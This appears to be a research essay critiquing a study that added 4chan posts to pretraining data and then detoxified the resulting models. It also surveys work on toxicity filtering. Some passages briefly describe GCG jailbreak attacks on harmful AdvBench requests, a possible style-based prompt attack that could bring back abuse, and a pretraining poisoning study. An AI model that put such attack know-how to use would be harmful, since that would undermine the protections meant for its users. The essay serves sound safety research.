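| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

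In every row except the first, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean model on both tests. This is strong evidence against the simplest imitation account, in which a detoxification method removes about the same fraction of toxicity from any model. Weak steering removed 12% of the clean model's toxicity on ToxiGen and 67% of the 4chan model's. On RealToxicityPrompts, it removed 20% and 56%, respectively. Each model's loss rose by only 0.03, so greater damage to the 4chan model can't explain the difference.

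Prompting offers an even simpler comparison, because there is no strength to set and both models end up with a loss of 2.62. With the prompt, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model by 3 points on ToxiGen and by 6 on RealToxicityPrompts, where the prompt had almost no effect on the clean model. Both are base models that weren't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt probably didn't work as an instruction. It may have made a 4chan-style continuation less likely, since posts on that board seldom follow an appeal for respectful language.

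### The same strength may not be the same push

The two models are harder to compare under medium and strong steering, which damaged the 4chan model about twice as much as the clean model. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23 and the clean model's by 0.12. Strong steering raised them by 0.61 and 0.28.

A possible reason is that the formula expresses the strength α in standard deviations (σ) of each model's own activations. If σ is larger in the 4chan model, the same α moves its activations further.

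There is some reason to expect a larger σ. Suppose that half of the probing texts are toxic and that a head's activations form two clusters along θ, one toxic and one harmless. If each cluster has a standard deviation of s and their centres are a distance D apart, then

σ² = s² + D²/4

With s = 1 and D = 1, σ is 1.12. If the clusters move apart until D = 2, σ rises to 1.41, and the push at α = 12 grows from 13.4 to 17.0. So by separating the clusters, 4chan text might both improve a model's toxicity probes and strengthen the steering. The effect would be small in a typical head, where accuracy improved by only about a point, but it could be larger in the 30 best heads.

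Li and colleagues don't report σ, so this is only a possibility. If the push against toxicity was instead the same size in both models, it did more damage to the model whose toxicity direction was supposed to be cleaner, which is the opposite of what the crowding theory predicts.

### Comparing at equal loss

Comparing the models at settings that did similar damage avoids the question of σ. Strong steering gave the clean model a loss of 2.88, and medium steering gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85. At these settings, the clean model scored 19.82 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 8.19. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model scored 13.33 and the 4chan model 14.28. The 4chan model therefore had a large advantage on ToxiGen but none on RealToxicityPrompts. The clean model's lead of 0.95 on RealToxicityPrompts is too small to count, because with 3,000 prompts per model the standard error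 of the difference could be as high as 0.9.

Drawing straight lines between the reported settings gives a rough comparison at three levels of loss:

| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

On both tests, the 4chan model's advantage is greatest when steering is weak and shrinks as steering gets stronger. On RealToxicityPrompts, it falls from nearly 4 points to about 2 and then disappears. Even at the strongest steering, part of the claim holds up, because the 4chan model started 15 points worse and caught up at the same loss, so its toxicity was easier to remove.

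The most striking figures, 2.63 for the 4chan model and 19.82 for the clean one, come from strong steering, where the two models' losses are far apart. Strong steering raises perplexity (e to the power of the loss) from about 13.5 to 18 for the clean model and from about 13.7 to 25 for the 4chan model.

Li and colleagues report benchmark results only for the base models, so there's no direct evidence of how well a steered model can answer questions. In a lay summary for the conference, they nevertheless describe models trained with some toxic data as "maintaining their abilities while being safer" after detoxification. The small rise in loss makes that plausible for weak steering, but it's doubtful for strong steering.

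The two tests may disagree because ToxiGen is closer to both the 4chan text and the steering method. ToxiGen statements are about minorities, who are frequent targets on the Politically Incorrect board. The researchers also trained the probes to recognize toxicity using ToxiGen texts. They mention no other source for the steering directions, so the directions probably come from ToxiGen too. They also don't mention keeping the probing texts separate from the test prompts. RealToxicityPrompts consists of openings from ordinary web pages that lead to many kinds of offence, so its scores are the better guide to how a steered model would behave on unfamiliar text.

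Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, so a model could also lower its ToxiGen score by changing the subject whenever they came up, without becoming any more polite about them. The researchers could have checked for this by having people rate a sample of the continuations, but they used only the classifier.

### The claim to beat every baseline

Li and colleagues write that the 10% model with weak steering "outperforms all baselines in detoxification" while keeping the lowest loss. The model scores 16.25 on ToxiGen and 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.65.

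The claim is correct for the four baselines that involve further training or changes to the pretraining data. Two are SFT and DPO applied to the clean model. The other two, MEDA and INST, are earlier methods that add toxicity labels to the pretraining text. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen but 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST scored 18.99 on ToxiGen but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73.

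The claim doesn't hold for everything the researchers tested. The clean model with strong steering scored 13.33 on RealToxicityPrompts, well below 20.09. The clean model also had a lower loss with prompting (2.62) and with weak steering (2.63), although it was more toxic in both cases. The researchers list prompting as a baseline, so the part of the claim about the lowest loss is false even among their own baselines.

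### SFT and DPO

The researchers also tested whether toxic pretraining data helps with methods more common than steering. They applied SFT and DPO to models whose pretraining data was 0% to 20% toxic. For SFT they used several datasets of example instructions and answers, including one for code. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset of ranked answers. It is unclear from the description whether DPO followed SFT or started from the base model.

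With SFT, adding 4chan data had only a small benefit. The model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 37.62 on ToxiGen, compared with 39.27 for the clean model, and 25.78 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 28.00. Its loss was slightly higher (2.71 vs. 2.68). Before SFT, its toxicity scores had been 8 and 15 points higher than the clean model's, so SFT reduced toxicity much more in the 4chan model than in the clean one.

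With DPO, the benefit was large. The ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 for the clean model to 33.91 with 5% 4chan data and 27.45 with 10%. The RealToxicityPrompts score fell from 29.67 to 19.85 and 13.02 at the same shares. The losses of the clean and 10% models differed by only 0.02. The best share was less clear than with steering, since the 15% model did slightly better than the 10% model on ToxiGen and about equally well on RealToxicityPrompts. Both scores were higher at 20%.

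The DPO result is the paper's most relevant for choosing real pretraining data, because DPO is a standard part of post-training and, unlike steering, has no strength to match between models. DPO also does better than steering on the test where steering looked weakest. Steering the 10% model to a loss of about 2.73 would give it a score of roughly 18 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 13.02 after DPO.

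The same result is some evidence against the crowding theory, which predicts a larger benefit with steering than with DPO. That prediction held on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model's advantage was 20 points with weak steering and 11 with DPO. But on RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage was about 17 points with DPO and no more than about 6 at any steering strength.

DPO also had an oddly small effect on the clean model, which improved by only 1.5 points on RealToxicityPrompts, while DPO with the same general-purpose data lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.08 to 13.02. Perhaps DPO taught the 4chan model to avoid sounding like a forum, which would remove much of the toxicity without requiring a clean representation of it. Li and colleagues don't test this or report variation between seeds for SFT or DPO.

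### Adversarial prompts

The last experiment tested harmful requests instead of rudeness. The researchers took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and attacked each model with the GCG search algorithm. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. These high rates are unsurprising because base models have had no safety training. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

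Li and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that toxic pretraining can harden a model against attack. But 46% and 38.5% of 200 prompts are 92 and 77 successful attacks, a difference of 15. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.5-point advantage therefore runs from about −2 to 17 points. If toxic pretraining made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researchers would have needed about 680 prompts per model. Since both models faced the same requests, a comparison prompt by prompt might be more precise, but the researchers report only the totals. None of these calculations allow for differences between training runs.

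The drop caused by steering, by contrast, is far too large to be chance in either model, but it's less clear what it means. The researchers steered against toxicity, not towards refusing requests, and strong steering damages a model's writing. A model that writes less coherently may fail to produce usable instructions for a crime without refusing to give them. This applies more to the 4chan model, whose loss under strong steering was 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so damage could account for some or all of the 7.5 points. Attacking the 4chan model under medium steering, where its loss was 2.85, would have been a fairer test.

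## What else could explain the 4chan result

The model trained on 10% 4chan text had more abuse in its training data than the clean model, but it also trained for longer and on a different kind of writing. The result may also depend on how the researchers chose the best share of 4chan text, how few models they trained and how well Perspective scored the output. Most of these factors could change the size of the effect but probably couldn't produce it alone. The style of 4chan posts, however, could explain much of the result without the crowding theory.

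### Longer training

Li and colleagues added 4chan text on top of a fixed amount of C4, so the model with 10% 4chan data trained on roughly 2 billion more tokens than the clean one. Longer training alone might sharpen a model's features and so make toxicity easier to steer, whatever the extra text was about. For models trained on the same number of tokens, the researchers compared only MMLU scores, which don't measure toxicity.

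Longer training is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Total training kept growing as the 4chan share rose from 10% to 25%, yet toxicity after steering went back up. The 10% model also had slightly worse loss on ordinary text than the clean model, despite its extra training tokens. Longer training could still account for some of the initial fall in toxicity.

A study of social bias included the kind of control that the Harvard experiment lacks. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences greatly reduced the models' bias toward stereotyped statements and slightly lowered their scores on language tests. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered the language scores equally but reduced bias less, so the toxic content affected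 bias, not just the size of the corpus. The equivalent control for the Harvard experiment would be a model trained on C4 plus another 2 billion tokens of C4.

### Forum style

4chan posts are mostly short replies, full of slang and often about politics, and users constantly tell each other off. Perspective rated only 37% of the archive's posts as toxic, so most of what the researchers added was not toxic text. They didn't train a model on polite forum posts for comparison, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of 4chan's other features.

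Style could matter because a model may learn abuse as part of a recognizable way of writing. If most of the insults in its training data came in short, slangy replies, pushing the model away from that style would remove most of the insults too. The insults in C4 are scattered across news sites, blogs and stories, so a model trained on it has no single style to push against. This explanation of why toxicity becomes easier to remove doesn't depend on how crowded the model's features are.

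The packaging account explains two results that the crowding theory explains poorly. A prompt asking for respectful language worked on the 4chan model even though nobody had trained it to follow instructions. DPO with general-purpose data also made the 4chan model far less toxic while barely changing the clean one. Which account is right may not matter to a developer who only wants polite output, but it matters a great deal for security because, if the packaging account is right, an attacker might bring back the abuse just by writing the prompt in the style of a 4chan thread.

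The rebukes could also help by themselves. A reply that calls the previous post hateful works a bit like a label, and a model that reads many such replies may learn which statements people find offensive. It might learn the same thing from polite disagreement on another forum.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides the closest independent evidence on how pretraining data affects DPO. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B from a 49-billion-token checkpoint in six branches, each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text. They then gave all six branches identical SFT and DPO. The DPO data was UltraFeedback, which Li and colleagues also used.

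After SFT, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then made them all refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch trained on educational web text and by 24.0 in the branch trained on safety text. The other four branches, trained on differently filtered web text, prose about values, mathematics or synthetic textbooks, had little or no protection against this drop.

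The Harvard models show a similar pattern. On ToxiGen, the gap between the clean model and the 10% model was under 2 points after SFT and over 11 after DPO. So it's plausible that pretraining data can change how DPO affects a model while barely changing how it behaves after SFT. But Lu and colleagues' safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers alongside critiques and revisions. As with 4chan, their results can't show whether the harmful text or the criticism caused the effect.

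Lu and colleagues also found that the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. Li and colleagues don't describe how they ordered the 4chan posts and the C4 pages. They probably mixed the two evenly, but if many of the posts came late in training, this could have contributed to the effect.

### A clean starting point

C4's developers filtered it with a blocklist of obscenities. If ordinary web data already contains enough toxicity for a model to represent it well, adding 4chan posts to C4 may only make up for the toxic text the filter removed. In that case, a developer with a less filtered corpus would gain nothing from adding toxic text and might exceed the best share of it. The experiment can't rule this out because all the Harvard models used C4 as their base.

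C4 may not be unusually clean, though. Longpre and colleagues' most lenient toxicity filter removed 2% of C4 but only 0.9% of the Pile, a corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. A blocklist of swearwords misses hostile pages that don't contain them. The Harvard model trained only on C4 had learned some of that hostility, since it scored 41.4 on ToxiGen before any detoxification.

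More toxic text seems to affect base models the same way whichever corpus they are trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of either C4 or the Pile made a model less toxic but worse at identifying toxicity. A filter that removed 9.2% of the Pile lowered the model's toxicity score on harmless openings from 44.4 to 39.9. But nobody has tested on the Pile, or on any other less filtered corpus, whether the model with more toxic text ends up less toxic after steering or DPO, which is the second half of the Harvard result.

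### Choosing the best share from two runs

The researchers chose the 10% share because it did best on ToxiGen, then reported ToxiGen scores for it. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose all five toxic shares were equally good and chance differences between their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest score would then be about 3.5 points below the true value on average. This bias is far too small to explain the 4chan model's 20-point lead under weak steering. It should be even smaller for the RealToxicityPrompts scores, because the researchers didn't use that test to choose the share.

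Selection does undermine the specific figure of 10%. After SFT, the ToxiGen scores were nearly the same at shares of 10%, 15% and 20% (37.62, 37.45 and 38.20). After DPO, 15% was slightly better than 10%. The data are consistent with a best share anywhere from about 10% to 15%, and the best share may differ between methods.

Having only two runs per mixture is a bigger problem for the small differences than for the large ones. Assume that each reported score is the average of both runs and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the difference between two mixtures is then

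√(s²/2 + s²/2) = s

With so few runs, a difference has to exceed about 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The 20-point lead on ToxiGen is significant if its standard error is below about 4.7 points. The lead on RealToxicityPrompts, just under 5 points, is significant only if its standard error is below 1.1 points.

Small models may well be that consistent. Trhlik and colleagues saw only minor variation when they repeated one of their pretraining experiments with four seeds, though they measured bias, not toxicity. Steered toxicity on ToxiGen was also lower than the clean model's at all five toxic shares, ten trained models in all, so an effect on ToxiGen is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller effect on RealToxicityPrompts is less certain.

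### What Perspective gets wrong

Perspective has well-documented faults. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), the classifier flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, labels replies that argue against hate as hateful, and systematically misses hate that takes background knowledge to recognize. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

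A fault distorts the comparison only if it affects one model more than the other. The dialect bias probably doesn't, since there is no particular reason for either model to write more African-American English than the other. The mislabelling of replies might even put the 4chan model at a disadvantage, if training on so many arguments has taught it to object to bigoted statements.

The most worrying of these faults is that Perspective can miss implicit hate. The Politically Incorrect board is full of coded abuse, so a model trained on it could still produce veiled insults when steering suppresses the open ones. Perspective could then score the output as polite when a person familiar with the board would not. However, the researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen, whose insults are mostly veiled, so steering should also suppress some coded hostility.

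A model can also get a low toxicity score by writing broken text or changing the subject. Li and colleagues checked for damage from steering by measuring cross-entropy loss on ordinary web pages. That check would miss a model that still predicts a recipe well but writes nonsense when a prompt mentions immigrants. Serious damage seems unlikely under weak steering, which barely raised either model's loss, but much more likely under strong steering.

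A second classifier would help, but it may share Perspective's faults. On the tweets examined in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so Perspective and OpenAI's tool share only about half their variance. Disagreement on that scale could easily change a gap of a few points, but it would be surprising if it eliminated a 20-point gap.

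Detoxify comes from Unitary, a company whose toxic-bert model has a dialect bias. In a test described in *How AI Fails* (2025), toxic-bert gave texts in African-American English an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for texts in standard American English.

Human raters aren't neutral either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In the first, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew the dialect its author probably spoke. In the second, annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to rate language hostile to Black people as less toxic. Anyone who uses human raters to check the 4chan result should therefore report who the raters were.

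### A small model with light post-training

All the Harvard models are the same size. If their stated width is right, they are half as wide as the published OLMo-1B and have well under a billion parameters. If crowding explains the result, the effect should be strongest in narrow models like these. The Harvard models also trained on very little text by current standards, so they had few chances to learn about toxicity from the hostile pages left in C4.

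Other experiments suggest that pretraining data may matter less in larger models after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models of several sizes trained on planted discussions favouring one of two rival entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured entity by 18.6 points before SFT and 7.4 points after, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained, even though the effect before SFT was about as large.

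A preference for one entity is much simpler than toxicity. But if toxicity behaves similarly, post-training in a large model would remove much of the harm done by 4chan data and perhaps much of the benefit.

The amount of earlier training matters too. Lu and colleagues found that the protection provided by 500 million tokens of safety text shrank to almost nothing when that text equaled only a few hundredths of a percent of the model's earlier training data. This fits the idea that the relative frequency of examples matters more than their absolute number, though a model late in its training may simply be harder to change. In the Harvard experiment, 4chan posts made up a tenth of the training data. A tenth of a 15-trillion-token training set would be 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more text than the whole 4chan archive supplied.

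### No independent replication

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the Harvard experiment. ICML accepted the paper after peer review, but reviewers don't rerun the training. Later papers cite it with approval. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes its findings as consistent with Li and colleagues' results, but it studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. It also says that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples.

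### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would train every model on the same number of tokens, say 22 billion, with the same C4 text making up 90% and only the other 10% varying. The table shows which choices for that 10% should make a model easier to detoxify than one that gets more C4 instead, where "easier" means lower toxicity at the same loss.

| Last 10% of the data | If crowding is the cause | If packaging is the cause | If forum text alone is the cause |
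|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 4chan posts | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| 4chan posts without the toxic ones | No change | No change | Easier |
| Posts from a polite forum | No change | No change | Easier |
| Toxic web pages in ordinary prose | Easier | No change | No change |

If the longer training was responsible, all the models should come out alike, because they all train for the same time.

There is enough non-toxic 4chan text for this experiment, which needs 2.2 billion tokens. The largest Harvard mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text. If toxic posts are about as long as the others, the 63% of posts that Perspective doesn't classify as toxic would supply about 3.5 billion. However, deleting the toxic posts would leave gaps in the conversations, and some angry replies would remain without the insults that prompted them.

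Rewriting the toxic posts would avoid the gaps. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to do this for 100,000 pairs of messages from the same archive. But a rewritten post may sound like the model that rewrote it. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite toxic sentences, bias fell surprisingly little, and they suspect that the rewriting introduced that model's own style and biases. Deletion is probably the better main test, with rewriting as a check.

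Toxic web pages are harder to find, but the researchers could take them from the pages that C4's blocklist rejected. They would have to exclude forums, and they would have to keep only pages that a classifier rates as toxic, because many of the rejected pages are medical or sexual rather than hostile. They should then dilute these pages with C4 until the mixture contains as much toxic text as the raw 4chan posts, about 0.8 billion tokens.

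The other requirements follow from the weaknesses of the first experiment:

- Spread the added text evenly through training, so that no model reads it last.
- Take the steering directions from texts that appear in none of the tests, and steer at many strengths so that every model can be compared at the same loss. Report σ, the spread that determines how hard each push is.
- Choose the best share on one set of prompts and report the results on another.
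- Train five models on each mixture. The lead of just under 5 points on RealToxicityPrompts would then be significant if s were below about 3.2 points, instead of 1.1.
- Score the output with two classifiers and have people rate a sample without knowing which model wrote it. Publish the output itself, since nobody will be able to recheck Perspective scores after the service closes.

After detoxifying each model, the researchers could easily test it with openings written as 4chan replies and openings in ordinary prose. If the abuse returns only after the 4chan openings, the detoxification has mostly suppressed 4chan's style.

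### What it would cost

Each Harvard run took under 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, or at most 192 GPU-hours. With five models per mixture, the bill would be as follows:

| Part of the experiment | Runs | GPU-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Five fillings, including extra C4 | 25 | 4,800 |
| Extra base text and raw 4chan on a less filtered corpus | 10 | 1,920 |
| Four more shares of raw 4chan, to find the best one | 20 | 3,840 |
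| Total | 55 | 10,560 |

The original 12 runs took at most 2,304 GPU-hours. The whole programme would occupy the same 16 chips for up to four weeks, costing about $32,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, not including post-training and human raters. A laboratory that could afford only the first row would still learn whether toxicity or forum style is responsible.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose making pretraining experiments cheaper by running many at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, they carried out ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, on topics including memorization, mathematical reasoning and data poisoning. Together the experiments changed only 1.8% of the data, and the researchers found negligible interaction between them.

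The method wouldn't work for the main comparison here, because a single model can't be trained both with and without 4chan posts, and all the mixtures would affect the same outcome. The added text also makes up 10% of the data, over five times the share used by all ten of their experiments combined.

A single training run could be used to test a narrower question, whether rare kinds of abuse are harder to steer away than common ones. Researchers could invent several dozen insults, plant each at a different frequency, and then try to suppress them one at a time. Bordt and Pawelczyk already did something similar with facts about fictional entities. But the crowding theory predicts that the insults would affect one another, because making one feature more common is supposed to leave less room for others. The researchers would need to repeat the run with the frequencies reassigned among the insults,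 to check that any differences come from frequency rather than from the particular insult or its neighbours.

Branching from a shared checkpoint, as Lu and colleagues did, would save more compute. At the Harvard experiment's rate, 500 million tokens of extra pretraining take under 4 GPU-hours, so 25 branches would take fewer GPU-hours than one full run. The branches would show only the effect of adding toxic text late in pretraining, and they would all share the quirks of one checkpoint, but they would be good enough to find out which fillings are worth a full run.

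## Experiments that take unsafe text out

Developers were removing toxic text long before anyone proposed adding it, so there is more evidence about removal. If the Harvard result reflects a general rule, filtered models should be less toxic at first but harder to detoxify afterwards. The removal experiments consistently show that filtered models are less toxic at first. Few of them tested whether these models are harder to detoxify, and the most direct early test found that steering worked about equally well on a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

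### What filters gain and what they cost

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to compare ways of choosing training text. To study toxicity, they removed documents from C4 and the Pile that Perspective scored above a cut-off, testing five cut-offs. They also tried the obscenity blocklist from the original C4 and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 185 billion tokens, so filtering made the training text less varied without reducing the amount each model trained on.

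The table shows the results for C4. The columns for toxic and harmless openings give the share of RealToxicityPrompts openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. The last two columns show how each model's performance at detecting toxic text and answering questions differs from the unfiltered model's, after fine-tuning for each task.

| Documents removed | Share left | Toxic openings | Harmless openings | Detection | Question answering |
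|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Blocklist | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8% | – |

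The strictest filter more than halved the rate for harmless openings and modestly lowered scores in detection and question answering. Detection fell mostly on DynaHate, a collection of statements designed to mislead classifiers. On one round of DynaHate, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On ToxiGen, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. These models were fine-tuned for the task, whereas the Harvard models had only four worked examples. Fine-tuning apparently makes up for most of the detection ability lost to filtering, at least on text like ToxiGen's.

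Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in score may be noise. The unfiltered C4 model appears in two of their result tables, with scores of 91.2 and 93.1 on the same detection dataset. A gap of less than two points on a single dataset therefore means little. The averages over all four detection tests agree closely between the two tables, so the overall trend is more reliable.

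The inverse filter comes closest to adding toxic text, because it raised the toxic share of the corpus above its natural level. It improved detection and question answering even though it left less training data. A quality filter that removed more than half of C4 also improved question-answering scores, by 0.7%. Removing books, which make up only 7% of the Pile, lowered those scores by 2.7%, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. The kind of text removed evidently matters more than the amount, so the smaller corpus is probably not the whole reason that toxicity filtering hurt question answering.

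Two years before the Harvard paper made a similar case, Longpre and colleagues argued from these results that pretraining should favour the ability to identify toxicity, since developers can reduce toxic output afterwards. But they didn't detoxify any of their models, so they couldn't tell whether the ones with more toxic training data would end up better behaved.

### Steering a filtered model

An earlier experiment at DeepMind did include that step. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. The filters used toxicity cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, much stricter than those of Longpre's group, and kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. Without a filter, 87% of toxic openings led to a toxic continuation. With the filters, that share fell to 63%, 56% and 41%.

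They then steered the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models). Like the Harvard group's steering method, PPLM uses a linear classifier to push the activations away from toxicity, but it also keeps the model's predictions close to those it would make without steering. The comparison is therefore directly relevant to the detoxification claim. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. The GPT-2 figures come from Gehman and colleagues.

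| Model | Toxic openings: unsteered | Toxic openings: steered | Harmless openings: unsteered | Harmless openings: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, unfiltered | 87% | 76% | 44% | 25% |
| C4, only documents up to 0.05 | 41% | 37% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 49% | 48% | 17% |

For toxic openings, steering reduced the toxicity rate by 13% in the unfiltered model and 10% in the filtered one. For harmless openings, the reductions were 43% and 47%, respectively. The filtered model was far less toxic both before and after steering, as the imitation account predicts.

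Toxicity was somewhat harder to detect from the filtered model's activations, which does fit the crowding theory. The PPLM classifier trained on those activations had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. But steering still removed about the same proportion of the toxicity.

The GPT-2 row looks more like the Harvard result. GPT-2 started with almost the same toxicity as the unfiltered C4 model, but steering removed much more of it. According to Welbl and colleagues, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus score at least 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 0.6% in C4. This would fit the theory that more toxic training text makes steering easier. But the two models also differ in design, training and probably PPLM settings, any of which could explain why steering worked better on GPT-2.

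The DeepMind comparison doesn't refute the Harvard result either. It covers the range below C4's natural level of toxicity, whereas the Harvard group went above it, and the benefit may begin only above that level. The filtered model was also weaker overall. Its loss on C4 was roughly that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The comparison does count against the broader idea that removing toxic text generally makes a model harder to steer.

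Most of that damage came from the strictest cut-off. At the milder cut-off of 0.2, loss rose only from 2.30 to 2.33 on the least toxic documents, but from 2.62 to 3.16 on the most toxic ones. A mild filter therefore makes a model somewhat worse at predicting toxic text but does very little other damage.

### Text by and about minorities

Filtering raised the loss more for text about some groups of people than others, which the average loss doesn't show. Welbl and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about men and women almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Before filtering, sentences about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 and 3.68), but their loss increased the most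 after filtering.

The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English (a loss of 5.53) than tweets in white-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened this gap too. Only about 0.07% of C4 documents are in African-American English, so a classifier that wrongly flags the dialect removes text that was already scarce.

These results concern pretraining data, whereas a better-known paper from the same year, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), is about detoxification methods such as PPLM. They found that these methods make models less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minorities, and blamed misleading correlations in the datasets that researchers use to define toxicity. If anything, their finding is a warning to developers who plan to skip filtering and steer the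 model later, since steering can harm the same groups. It isn't an argument for keeping toxic text in pretraining.

Biased classifiers also distort the measurement of toxicity. Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues showed that filtering reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Among the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective therefore underestimates how much strict filtering reduces toxicity, which may mislead studies that rely on it alone.

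### Training on only the safest pages

Toxicity filters don't target polite instructions for committing a crime. Maini and colleagues used a broader definition of unsafe text and measured whether models complied with harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and gave each web page a safety score from 0 to 5:

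- 0: nothing unsafe.
- 1: mild profanity, or a casual mention of alcohol.
- 2: minor insults, amateur financial or medical advice, or a brief mention of politics or religion.
- 3: stereotypes, moderate violence or non-graphic sexual content.
- 4: slurs, extremist beliefs or detailed references to crime.
- 5: threats, hate speech or instructions for illegal acts.

The researchers scored the pages with two classifiers and used the higher score for each page. They had trained one of the classifiers partly on 3,000 posts from 4chan.

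They then changed the pretraining data step by step. All the models went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and then benign fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | ASR |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
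| The same, plus rewritten pages that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages that had scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags and filtered decoding | about 8% |

To make the rewritten pages, a language model explained their content in a safer form, such as a textbook chapter or a podcast. One page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals are dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The moral education texts are those dialogues rewritten as articles.

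Harmfulness tags, by contrast, keep the unsafe text in the training data. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. The model thus learned to predict the marker in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, an algorithm called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. From the rest, it keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

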